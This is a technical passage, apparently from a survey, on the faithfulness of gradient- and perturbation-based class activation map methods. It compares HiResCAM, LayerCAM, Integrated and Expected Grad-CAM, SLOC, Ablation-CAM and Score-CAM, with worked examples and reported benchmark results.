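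XGrad-CAM's errors within a channel always cancel, because its weight is the average of the channel's gradients, weighted by its responses. Here it takes 3.2 points away from the top left cell and adds 1.6 to each of the two cells on the right. These errors don't violate either axiom, since the axioms constrain only totals. A map could put all 6 points of channel 1 in the bottom left cell, where neither channel responds, and still satisfy both. Constraining the location requires a stricter form of sensitivity, in which the value given to each response must equal the change in the score when that response alone becomes zero. HiResCAM meets this requirement in the example.

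### The proof for one linear layer

Draelos and Carin prove that this holds for every network whose last convolutional layer feeds directly into one linear layer. Such a network has a separate weight for every position of every channel, and its class score is

$$y^c=\sum_k\sum_{i,j} w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij}+b^c$$

where $b^c$ is the bias. The gradient of $y^c$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is simply $w^{c,k}_{ij}$. Substituting it into the HiResCAM formula gives

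$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij}\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \sum_{i,j}H^c_{ij}=y^c-b^c$$

Each cell of the map is one part of the sum that the network computes. Setting all responses in a cell to zero lowers the score by exactly $H^c_{ij}$, regardless of which other cells are already zero, so positive cells raised the score and negative cells lowered it. Draelos and Carin compare this to a regression $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ completely explain a single prediction. Leaving out the bias loses no image-specific information, since it is the same for every image. On the same network, Grad-CAM averages the linear layer's weights over all positions and so discards what the layer learned about where a feature matters.

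On GAP networks, HiResCAM, like other methods, reproduces the CAM heatmap at the last convolutional layer. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same heatmap there even if the averaging isn't followed by a single linear layer, because averaging gives every position in a feature map the same influence on later layers.

This probably explains why switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM on MobileNetV2 barely changed the heatmaps in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026). Standard MobileNetV2 averages its last feature maps globally, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would agree on a grid of any size. The paper instead attributes the similarity to the small 7 by 7 grid.

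### Where the guarantee ends

HiResCAM runs on VGG-16, but the proof doesn't apply because the network has three fully connected layers after its last feature maps, with ReLUs between them. Features that count only in combination, like the beak and the wing, can again get double credit. For example, if their responses $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, both gradients are 1, so the map adds up to 2 although the score is 1. In a saturated network, the map can instead omit a feature that mattered.

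HiResCAM has the same channel totals as XGrad-CAM, so the small axiom errors that Fu and colleagues measured for XGrad-CAM on VGG-16 also apply to HiResCAM. But those errors concern the totals, not whether the values are in the right cells.

A weaker guarantee does hold on any network. If the later layers don't use a cell at all, its gradients are zero and HiResCAM leaves it blank. A method with one weight per channel will still colour the cell if a positively weighted channel responds there. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) show in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that most CAM methods can make this error. They trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of the image, and still found positive scores there.

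For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend choosing a network that the proof covers. In a later paper, they suggest converting other networks by keeping a single fully connected layer and, if the network needs the depth, replacing the others with 1×1 convolutions. These combine the channels within each cell without mixing cells, so they keep the layout while placing the nonlinear steps before the explained layer. As with CAM, this requires rebuilding and retraining the network.

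The guarantee also holds only at the last convolutional layer. At an earlier layer, the remaining convolutions and ReLUs lie between the feature maps and the score, so the score is no longer a simple sum over cells. When HiResCAM is applied to the input image, it becomes gradient times input, a pixel-level method. According to Draelos and Carin, the maps from this method are too noisy to distinguish one class from another.

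The proof also does not cover the step from cells to pixels. Draelos and Carin consider enlarging the grid acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. *FAME* shows that this assumption can fail in face-recognition networks. When it does, a cell with the correct value can colour the wrong part of the photograph.

Users often apply HiResCAM to networks that its proof of faithfulness doesn't cover. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of wildlife monitoring, uses it to explain how the object detector Faster R-CNN detects animals in aerial images. Keeping the gradients separate makes sense for small animals that blend into the background. But the detector has several nonlinear layers after the layer used for the heatmap, so the proof doesn't apply.

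### LayerCAM and the loss of negative evidence

LayerCAM also keeps a gradient for each position, but only if it is positive:

$$L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed *LayerCAM* to locate objects and outline them more precisely, partly by combining maps from several layers of a network. They evaluated it on those tasks, which measure localization, not faithfulness.

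In the two-channel example, the only response with a positive gradient is the 8 in the top left cell, so LayerCAM gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

HiResCAM's heatmap looks the same as LayerCAM's after its final ReLU removes the −4 and the −1. Before that step, HiResCAM's values add up to the score of 3, while LayerCAM's add up to 8 and don't show that parts of the image counted against the class.

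The displayed maps also differ when a cell contains both positive and negative evidence. Suppose a third channel contributes −9 in the top left. The cell now lowers the score by 1 overall, so HiResCAM leaves it blank, but LayerCAM still shows 8. Someone who wants to find all the evidence for the class may prefer LayerCAM, because HiResCAM doesn't show the positive contribution. But LayerCAM's red cell is misleading as an explanation of the score, because the network would have given the class a higher score without that part of the image.

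The usual reason for dropping negative gradients, according to Lerma and Lucas, is that they mark places where another class is present, such as a cat when the target class is dog. Dropping them makes sense for outlining the dog, but if the cat lowered the dog score, a faithful account of the score has to include it. Using only positive gradients also doesn't reliably keep the cat out of the dog's heatmap, as the poor class discrimination of Grad-CAM++ showed.

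A similar variant applies the ReLU to each product of gradient and response before summing over channels. *Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification* (2025) lists it separately from LayerCAM, as GradCAM-ElementWise. The two methods are identical when applied to a layer that ends in a ReLU, because the layer's responses are never negative, so a product can be positive only where the gradient is positive.

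### Why a less faithful map can fit the object better

To compare HiResCAM with Grad-CAM, Draelos and Carin needed networks on which the two methods differ but the proof still holds. They took a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, removed the global averaging, and added a convolutional layer with 512 channels and one linear layer. They trained both on Pascal VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes, and tested them on 1,449 validation images.

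Their first measure is the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each heatmap and the locations the network used. HiResCAM scores 0 for every class, as the proof implies, because on these networks the locations used are by definition the HiResCAM map. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, so averaging the gradients changed the maps much more for some classes than for others.

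They also compared the heatmaps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, using intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the highlighted region and the object divided by the area they cover together. They chose the best cut-off for the highlighted region separately for each method, class and network. Grad-CAM scored higher than HiResCAM on both networks, with 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet and 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet. However, HiResCAM did better in nine of the 20 classes on the DenseNet.

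Crowd workers also thought Grad-CAM's heatmaps fit the objects better. Draelos and Carin showed them pairs of heatmaps from the ResNet, one made by Grad-CAM and one by HiResCAM, for 250 combinations of image and class, without saying which method had made each map. Five people judged each pair. They more often called the Grad-CAM map more focused on the object in 18 of the 20 classes, and smoother or rounder in all 20. For sofas, 80% of the answers about focus were for Grad-CAM and 13% were for HiResCAM.

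Draelos and Carin explain these results by Grad-CAM's tendency to highlight more of an object than the network used. Classifiers tend to rely on small, distinctive parts of an object, such as a dog's face. A channel that responds to fur may be active over the whole dog even if the later layers use it only near the head. Grad-CAM gives that channel one weight and colours the whole dog, which matches the outline better than the face alone. Their evidence is a worked example on one photograph, in which Grad-CAM emphasized channels that happened to cover more of the object, so they present the explanation as a suggestion. Grad-CAM's map isn't always the bigger one, either. For potted plants, 68% of the answers called the HiResCAM map bigger. In one such photograph, Grad-CAM made it look as if the network had used only the plant, but HiResCAM showed that it had also used other parts of the scene.

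In this experiment the less faithful method had the higher IoU, which is a reason not to choose an explanation method by its IoU. Draelos and Carin propose first choosing a provably faithful method, then using its IoU to learn about the network. They take the low scores as a sign that their networks partly relied on backgrounds and accompanying objects. They may be right, but IoU is also low when a network uses only part of the object, such as a dog's face, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

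Fine maps can also highlight too little of the image. Hasany and colleagues average the gradients within a window of adjustable size before multiplying them by the responses. A window of one cell gives HiResCAM, and a window as large as the grid gives Grad-CAM. In their segmentation examples, the network often could not reproduce its prediction from only the part of the image that the finest maps highlighted. Taking the largest gradient in each window instead of the average kept more of the image and brought the prediction closer to the original. They show this on a few sample images, and revealing more of an image would tend to help even if the map were no more faithful.

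### Training on the heatmap: AxialNet

HiResCAM's guarantee is most useful when someone intends to act on the heatmap. Draelos and Carin (2021), in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, built AxialNet for this purpose. A CT volume is a stack of cross-sectional slices. AxialNet runs the same convolutional network on each slice (in practice, on groups of three neighbouring slices) and passes the result through one linear layer to score 80 kinds of abnormality. It then averages the scores over the $H$ slices. Averaging is linear, so the gradient at each position is the linear layer's weight divided by $H$, and the proof still applies.

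This design was also more accurate in a test on a subset of the data. AxialNet reached a median AUROC of 67.5%, compared with 62.0% for a version with global average pooling, which would have allowed plain CAM. AUROC is the chance that a scan with an abnormality scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 50%.

On some scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if AxialNet had diagnosed lung abnormalities from the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM showed that it had used the lungs. Draelos and Carin suspect that the cause is channels that detect light grey tissue. Such a channel would respond to the abnormal patches in the lung but more strongly to the heart, and because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, it would highlight the heart more.

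HiResCAM also revealed a real fault in AxialNet. The model predicted atherosclerosis of the great vessels (the large arteries and veins near the heart) in an overweight patient, but the heatmap highlighted fat in the body wall. Body fat is a risk factor for the disease, so the model may have used it as a spurious cue. In a thinner patient with obvious atherosclerosis, the predicted probability was only 108% above average, compared with 170% for the overweight patient.

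To discourage such shortcuts, Draelos and Carin added a mask loss, a penalty during training for heatmap values outside the organ where an abnormality belongs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{forbidden}}\log(1-a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the heatmap's value in cell $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty for a forbidden cell is 0 at a value of 0, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.3 at 0.9. Allowed cells can stay blank without penalty, because a nodule fills only a small part of a lung. Marking the allowed regions by hand would have taken decades, so software derived them from the radiologists' reports and from automatic outlines of the organs. The training loss was the usual classification loss plus one third of the mask loss.

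They measured the effect with OrganIoU, which despite its name is not an intersection over union. After a cut-off has turned the heatmap into highlighted and blank cells, it is the share of highlighted cells that lie in the allowed organ:

$$\text{OrganIoU}=\frac{\text{allowed}}{\text{allowed}+\text{forbidden}}$$

When training and testing used all 36,316 scans, the mask loss raised OrganIoU from 20.7% to 27.6%, a 33% relative improvement. For Grad-CAM maps of the same two networks, OrganIoU rose only from 20.1% to 21.4%, so someone relying on Grad-CAM would have missed most of the change. For the thinner patient, the predicted probability rose to 157% above average, and the heatmap moved towards the vessel.

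After this improvement, an average of more than 70% of the highlighted area was still outside the right organ. The mask loss also acts on cells, and a cell over the vessel can draw on pixels from the body wall, so training could move the evidence into allowed cells without removing the shortcut. The better score for the thinner patient suggests this didn't happen there, but that is only one case. Draelos and Carin add that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. For example, a network could detect pneumonia from compression artefacts inside the lungs, and its heatmap would look correct.

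## Correcting for saturated and noisy gradients

HiResCAM keeps every gradient in its own cell, but it doesn't correct for saturation. Take a score that depends on a single response $a$:

$$y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a)$$

At $a=2$, the feature has raised the score from 0 to 1, but the gradient is 0 because the score is flat beyond $a=1$. Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM, HiResCAM and LayerCAM all multiply the response by its gradient, so they assign this feature zero importance.

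Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, looked for saturation in VGG-16, AlexNet and ResNet-50. They scaled 25 ImageNet images by factors between 0 (black) and 1 (the original). The class scores changed quickly near black and then levelled off, and the softmax probabilities levelled off even sooner. Most of an image's effect on the score therefore builds up far from the full-strength image, which is where Grad-CAM takes its gradient. (A level score doesn't prove that every gradient is zero, since positive and negative ones can cancel.)

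### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, the method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, takes the gradient at many points between a baseline and the input. For a model $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, feature $i$ gets

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+s\,(x-x')\big)\,ds$$

The variable $s$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. To see what these values add up to, write $g(s)=F(x'+s(x-x'))$ for the model's output along the path. By the chain rule,

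$$g'(s)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+s\,(x-x')\big)$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the $\mathrm{IG}_i$. Integrating the left-hand side gives $g(1)-g(0)$, which is $F(x)-F(x')$. Integrated gradients therefore satisfies conservation, which most of this literature calls completeness. The proof also works for ReLU networks, whose output is continuous along the path even though its slope jumps at some points.

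In the saturated example, the path from 0 to 2 is $a=2s$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct answer.

The same calculation corrects the double credit that HiResCAM gives when the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ and $a=b=1$. On the path from zero, both gradients are 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so each feature gets 1/2 instead of 1.

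### Integrated Grad-CAM

Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Grad-CAM*, apply this idea to feature maps. They start from a black image and brighten it in $m$ equal steps until it becomes the photograph. At each step $t$ they run the network forwards and backwards, which yields the feature maps $A^k(t)$ and Grad-CAM's channel weights $\alpha_k^c(t)$. They subtract the feature maps of the black image, form a Grad-CAM map from the differences and average the maps. Up to a constant factor, the result is

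$$M^c=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c(t)\,\big[A^k(t)-A^k(0)\big]\Big)$$

The proof of conservation doesn't carry over to this formula, even without the ReLU and the averaging over positions. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the small change made in that step, while Integrated Grad-CAM multiplies it by the total change from the black image up to that step. If the saturated response grows evenly from 0 to 2, its value is $\int_0^{1/2}2s\,ds=1/4$. A response that also grows to 2 but adds to the score without saturating gets $\int_0^1 2s\,ds=1$. Their true contributions are 1 and 2, so the saturated feature should appear half as strong as the other, but it appears a quarter as strong. This is still an improvement on Grad-CAM, which gives it zero.

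Sattarzadeh and colleagues tested Integrated Grad-CAM on the 4,952 test images of Pascal VOC 2007, with 50 steps per image. They kept only the 15% of pixels that each heatmap ranked highest and measured how much confidence the network lost. On VGG-16, the average loss was 47.96% with Integrated Grad-CAM and 49.47% with Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, the losses were 34.49% and 35.80%. Localization also improved on VGG-16, where the share of top-ranked pixels inside the object's bounding box rose from 51.7% to 55.6%. With 20 steps, Integrated Grad-CAM took 54.8 milliseconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM.

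The gain on ResNet-50 probably has little to do with saturation. On a GAP network like ResNet-50, the gradients at the last feature maps are the same at every brightness, so averaging them along the path changes nothing. What does change is the feature maps, because the heatmap now includes those of the darker copies. (This assumes gradients of the class score. The softmax probability can saturate on any network.)

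### What counts as absence

Every value from integrated gradients is relative to the baseline. In the saturated example, a baseline of 0 gives the feature a value of 1, while a baseline of 1 gives it 0. Both are correct, since the score is already 1 when the response is 1. The choice between them depends on which baseline represents the absence of the feature.

A black image is the usual baseline, but it works poorly for some features. If integrated gradients is applied directly to pixels, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline, even when black fur is what identifies the animal. Integrated Grad-CAM has a related problem, because a channel that responds as strongly to the black image as to the black fur has a difference of zero and drops out of the heatmap.

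Expected gradients, which Buono and colleagues build on, averages results over many baseline images drawn from a dataset instead of relying on one. The averaged values add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score of the baseline images. Black fur gets credit whenever the baseline image has something else in its place.

The choice of dataset now matters instead. If every reference X-ray has the same metal token in the same corner as the X-ray being explained, the token's pixels never differ from the baseline, so they get no credit, however strongly the network responds to them. Testing whether a network relies on such a token would require reference images without it.

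### Gradients that change too quickly

Gradients can mislead even where nothing is saturated. Add a tiny ripple to a linear score:

$$y=a+0.002\sin(1000a)$$

Suppose the score for a response $a$ is $a + 0.002\sin(1000a)$. The sine ripple never changes the score by more than 0.002, but the gradient, $1+2\cos(1000a)$, swings between −1 and 3, so two responses 0.003 apart can have gradients of opposite sign. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) traces the noise in real gradients to sharp transitions in ReLU networks, whose predictions sometimes depend on individual pixels.

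The usual remedy is SmoothGrad, which adds random Gaussian noise $\epsilon_j$ to $n$ copies of the input and averages their gradients:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla F(x+\epsilon_j)$$

In the ripple example, averaging over 50 copies with noise of standard deviation 0.005 typically brings the gradient to within about 0.2 of the underlying line's slope, which is 1.

This average approximates the gradient of the model's noise-averaged output rather than the gradient of the output itself. If the network responds sharply to a few pixels, the smoothed gradient understates that response. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the resulting distortion an "explanation gap" and argue that methods that smooth explanations, including Grad-CAM, lose some faithfulness.

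Smoothing also does little to correct saturation. At $a=2$ in the first example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 practically never brings the response below 1, so the average gradient stays at 0. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the copies fall below 1, so the average gradient is about 0.16. Multiplying it by the response gives 0.32 instead of 1.

Smooth Grad-CAM++ (2019) applies this averaging to the gradients in Grad-CAM++. The evidence for it is mixed. He, Pan and Yao (2025) found in *CF-CAM* that, on chest X-rays, it lowered Average Drop from 29.85% to 27.36% compared with Grad-CAM++. It did slightly worse on both deletion and insertion, which remove or reveal pixels in order of importance and track the network's confidence. Buono and colleagues measured how much heatmaps for VGG-16 change when the image changes slightly. The average change was 0.27 for Smooth Grad-CAM++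 and 0.15 for Grad-CAM++, although smoothing should reduce it. This is possibly because the method draws new random noise every time, which adds variation if the number of copies is small.

CF-CAM filters the gradients of a single image. It does not change the gradients of the quarter of channels that respond most strongly. It groups the remaining channels by the similarity of their feature maps, discards those that fit no group, and smooths the gradients across the channels in each group at each position. He et al. tested it with a ResNet-50 trained to detect tuberculosis, on a dataset of 662 X-rays, a tenth of which they set aside for testing. Average Drop was about 27%, compared with about 30% for Grad-CAM++, and CF-CAM had the best deletion and insertion scores of the seven methods compared. It took 712 milliseconds per image, while Grad-CAM++ took 14.

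CF-CAM's heatmaps also changed least when He and colleagues added noise to the gradients. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a method that ignored the gradients would score perfectly on this test, and the published formula partly ignores them. Its softmax over the averaged gradients makes every channel weight positive, so a channel that lowers the score still adds to the heatmap. When the averaged gradients are much smaller than 1, the softmax also makes the weights nearly equal.

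### Weights that minimize infidelity

Path averaging and noise averaging both replace a single gradient with the average of gradients computed on changed inputs. *Not All CAMs Are Complete* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2026), first circulated as *Expected Grad-CAM*, treats both as special cases of one framework. The user chooses a distribution of perturbations to the input, and the framework derives the weights that best predict how the score responds to them.

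The measure of a good prediction is infidelity, which Buono and colleagues take from earlier work by Yeh and colleagues. Let $I$ be a perturbation, a list of the amounts to subtract from each feature, and let $\Phi$ be the list of weights. The explanation predicts that the score will fall by $I^\top\Phi$, the sum of each amount times its weight. Infidelity is the mean squared error of this prediction:

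$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\Phi-[F(x)-F(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Minimizing it is a least-squares problem, as in linear regression. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Phi=\big(\mathbb{E}[II^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(F(x)-F(x-I))\big]$$

provided that the matrix has an inverse. Completeness enters through the last bracket. Take a list of weights $\varphi(x,I)$ for one perturbation, such as the average gradient on the path from $x-I$ to $x$. If it is complete, then $I^\top\varphi(x,I)$ equals $F(x)-F(x-I)$ and can replace it in the equation without changing the result. Smoothed gradients generally don't have this property, as the 0.32 in the saturated example shows. The 2026 paper states that completeness is both necessary and sufficient for optimal weights, and that methods based on SmoothGrad are therefore provably suboptimal.

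Which weight is optimal depends on the perturbations. For the saturated feature at $a=2$, suppose the only perturbation subtracts 2. The score falls by 1, so the best weight is 0.5, which predicts the fall exactly. If the only perturbation subtracts 0.1, the score doesn't change and the best weight is 0, the same as the ordinary gradient. Now suppose half of the perturbations subtract 2 and half subtract 1. The true falls are 1 and 0, and the best weight is $1/2.5=0.4$, which predicts falls of 0.8 and 0.4 and has an infidelity of 0.1. This weight isn't complete for either perturbation, although the weights averaged to get it were each complete for their own perturbation.

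Expected Grad-CAM is the practical version of the framework. For each sample, it draws a baseline image from a dataset and picks a random point on the path from that baseline to a slightly smoothed copy of the photograph. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps at that point and scales it by the layer's response to the difference between photograph and baseline. It then averages the results over samples and positions. The sampled formula replaces the inverse matrix with a smoothing kernel. The framework reduces to Integrated Grad-CAM with a single constant baseline and a straight path, and to SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise around the photograph. Expected Grad-CAM still gives each channel a single weight, so it cannot correct position errors within a channel.

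The figures below come from the 2024 version. The insertion scores are averages over 5,000 ImageNet images, and the running times are for VGG-16 on small images.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 (higher is better) | Insertion, ResNet-50 (higher is better) | Infidelity, VGG-16 (lower is better) | Running time relative to Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.86 | 8.12 | 1 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.62 | 0.86 | 7.88 | 1 |
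| HiResCAM | 0.57 | 0.86 | 5.73 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.58 | 0.84 | 7.98 | 1 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.44 | 0.74 | 7.50 | 20 |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.86 | 8.92 | 26 |
| Expected Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.87 | 4.99 | 19 |

Expected Grad-CAM has the best insertion scores, but on VGG-16 XGrad-CAM achieves 40% of Expected Grad-CAM's improvement over Grad-CAM without extra computation. Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Expected Grad-CAM all have a deletion score of 0.09 on VGG-16. On ResNet-50 the gain in insertion score is only 0.01, as expected for a network with global average pooling. HiResCAM comes close to the lowest infidelity with a single backward pass.

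Expected Grad-CAM seems to have a much larger advantage in a separate test on 500 small CIFAR-10 images, but differences this large probably reflect the scale of the heatmap values more than faithfulness. On VGG-16, its infidelity is more than 300 times lower than Grad-CAM's. In the same test, Integrated Grad-CAM's infidelity is about a million times higher than Grad-CAM's, although the two usually produce similar heatmaps. Infidelity depends on the absolute size of the values as well as their pattern, so multiplying a good map by 1,000 makes its score much worse.

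Some of the other results need checking. In one table, Integrated Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM have identical values on seven of eight measures, which is implausible for two such different methods and may be a copying error.

### Completeness in parts of the image

Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, argue that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. It isn't sufficient because anyone can rescale a map until its values add up to the required total, so even a flat map that explains nothing can pass. It isn't necessary, they argue, because Grad-CAM and other incomplete methods do well in tests of faithfulness.

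In their comparison on 10,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, integrated gradients, which is complete, had an insertion score of 37.1, well below Grad-CAM's 56.7. It did better on deletion, with 7.8 against 12.6 (lower is better). Some of this difference may come from the shape of the maps, since integrated gradients produces scattered pixels and Grad-CAM produces smooth patches. Still, completeness doesn't guarantee a high insertion score.

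This contradicts the claim of Buono and colleagues less than it appears to. Haddad and colleagues criticize a single sum over the whole map, whereas the optimality result concerns the much stronger requirement of completeness for every perturbation in a distribution. The remedy Haddad and colleagues propose is similar to that requirement, since it requires approximately correct sums over many parts of the image.

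Their method, SLOC, hides random patches of the image behind black. Let $m$ be a mask with 1 for each visible pixel and 0 for each hidden one, and let $r(x^m)$ be the class probability for the masked image minus that for an all-black image. If $a$ is the heatmap, the sum of its values over the visible pixels is $a\cdot m$. The completeness gap is the difference $r(x^m)-a\cdot m$. SLOC looks for the map that makes these gaps small over a set $\mathcal{M}$ of masks:

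$$\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\frac{1}{|m|}\big(r(x^m)-a\cdot m\big)^2$$

Here $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of masks and $|m|$ is the number of visible pixels. The formula is an infidelity with random masks as the perturbations, except that it includes this weighting and measures the score a region produces on its own instead of how much the score drops when the region is removed.

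Consider an image with two halves and a response of 0.8. If the left half alone also gives 0.8 and the right half alone gives 0, the map (0.8, 0) matches all three responses. The flat map (0.4, 0.4) has the right total but is off by 0.4 on each half. If the network needs both halves, so that each alone gives 0, no map can match all three responses. The formula is then smallest at (0.2, 0.2), which adds up to only half of the full response. Haddad and colleagues accept such compromises, which is why the title includes the word "soft".

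According to the supplement to *Soft Local Completeness*, SLOC uses 1,000 masks, half with patches 32 pixels wide and half with patches 56 pixels wide. It runs the network once on each masked image and adjusts the map in 500 steps of gradient descent. Two penalties favour smooth maps with few large values. The method needs no gradients of the network, so saturation and gradient noise don't affect it. But it needs 1,000 forward passes for the masks and, by the published procedure, up to 1,300 more to choose how much of the image to hide.

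On ResNet-50, SLOC scored 58.3 on insertion and 8.3 on deletion, better than Grad-CAM on both. A variant did better still, but it uses the insertion and deletion scores to pick the best map from the optimization, so its results are little evidence of faithfulness. Even the standard version has an advantage, because it learns from images with blacked-out patches and the tests also black out pixels. Haddad and colleagues report similar trends with other baselines, though they call the right choice of baseline an open question.

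They also used FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds from which researchers can remove whole parts such as the beak. The networks train on birds with missing parts, so these images are closer to their training data than photographs with black patches are. SLOC's overall score was 0.78, compared with 0.72 for Grad-CAM and 0.63 for integrated gradients.

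## Replacing gradients by measured changes in the score

A gradient predicts how the score would respond to a small change. Instead, one can make a large change, run the network again and record the new score. Saturation doesn't distort this measurement. In the saturated example, setting the response to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the feature gets full credit.

### Switching off one channel at a time

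Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy introduced in 2020, sets one whole feature map to zero, runs the rest of the network and records how far the class score falls. It then restores the channel and moves on to the next. In the version that Fu and colleagues tested, the channel weight is the fall divided by the channel's total response:

$$w_k=\frac{y^c-y^c_{\setminus k}}{\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}}$$

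The channel's values in the heatmap then add up to the fall in the score, as the sensitivity axiom requires. The original version instead divides every fall by roughly the class score, which is the same for all channels. Suppose removing either of two channels lowers the score by 2, but the first channel's responses total 10 and the second's total 1. The original version gives both channels the same weight, so the first adds ten times as much to the heatmap although both matter equally to the score.

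The drops in class score from removing channels one at a time need not add up to that score. On VGG-16, the sum of the Ablation-CAM map differed from the class score by an average of 14.5% of the score, compared with 5.1% for XGrad-CAM. Part of Ablation-CAM's error is the score that remains when every channel is zero. The rest comes from interactions between channels, because the effect of removing one depends on which others are present.

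Ablation-CAM needs 513 forward passes for a layer with 512 channels, one with every channel on and one for each channel switched off. Switching off a channel doesn't affect earlier layers, so the extra passes can start at that layer, and software can run many of them together. Even so, Ablation-CAM took 35 times as long as Grad-CAM in tests by Fu and colleagues. At the last convolutional layer of a GAP network, the extra passes only reproduce Grad-CAM's weights.

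### Using feature maps as masks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, change the image and leave the channels alone. Their method enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the photograph by it. What remains is the part of the picture where the channel responded, fading to black elsewhere. The network then scores this masked picture. If $X$ is the photograph, $M_k$ the mask from channel $k$, $X_b$ a black image and $f^c$ the network's output for class $c$, the channel weight is

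$$w_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}},\qquad s_k=f^c(X\circ M_k)-f^c(X_b)$$

where $\circ$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The score of the black image has no effect on the result, because subtracting the same number from every $s_k$ leaves the weights unchanged. The method therefore also needs 513 forward passes for 512 channels. These passes have to start from the pixels, so they cost more than those of Ablation-CAM.

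The exponentials make every weight positive, so Score-CAM can't show evidence against a class. They also make the weights depend heavily on whether the output is a raw class score or a probability. The published algorithm uses raw class scores, so a channel that scores 5 points higher than another gets 148 times the weight. With probabilities, which the definitions in the same paper use, two values of $s_k$ differ by at most 1, so no weight can be more than 2.7 times another. The heatmap is then close to an unweighted sum of all the feature maps.

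A more basic limitation is that the weight depends on the image region a channel highlights, not on how the channel affects the score. If one channel raises the cat score and another lowers it, but both respond in the same pattern, they produce the same mask and get the same weight.

Wang and colleagues motivate the method with an example of what they call false confidence. They took three feature maps with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021 and used each as a mask. The map with the highest weight, which covered an animal's head, raised the target score least. But Grad-CAM's weight is a rate per unit of response, so it has to be multiplied by the responses to measure a contribution. The masked score also differs from a contribution because it measures how well the region does with the rest of the picture dark.

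On 2,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16, Score-CAM's Average Drop was 31.5%, compared with 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 45.5% for Grad-CAM++. The differences in insertion (0.386 against Grad-CAM's 0.357) and deletion (0.077 against 0.089) were smaller. Wang and colleagues also measured the share of each heatmap's total value that fell inside the object's bounding box, using 500 images in which the object filled at most half the picture. This share was 63.7% for Score-CAM and 48.1% for Grad-CAM.

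That lead nearly disappeared in a later comparison. In *IS-CAM*, Naidu, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) used the same measure and network on 2,000 randomly chosen images and found 43.07% for Score-CAM and 42.69% for Grad-CAM. Their method, Integrated Score-CAM, applies each mask at several strengths and averages the resulting scores. They used 15 strengths, so a layer of 512 channels needs 7,680 masked images. It scored almost the same as Score-CAM, with an insertion score of 48.13% against 48.22% and identical deletion scores of 9.92%.

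Some of their other figures can't be right as described. For Score-CAM on VGG-16, they report an Average Drop of 66.03% and say that masking raised the network's confidence on 51.85% of the images. Every image whose confidence rises has a drop of zero, so the average over all images could be at most 48.15% if confidence means a probability. *MetaCAM* (2023) describes comparisons between CAM methods as largely inconsistent in which methods they include and how they measure performance.

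### Redundant channels and the Shapley value

Removing one channel at a time gives misleading weights when two channels are redundant. Let the score be $y=\max(a,b)$, with $a=b=1$. Setting either channel alone to 0 leaves the score at 1, so Ablation-CAM gives both channels a weight of zero and the heatmap is blank, although the two channels together account for the whole score. Real networks have this kind of redundancy. In the X-ray network of Zech and colleagues, most cells of the grid each contained enough information to identify the hospital system.

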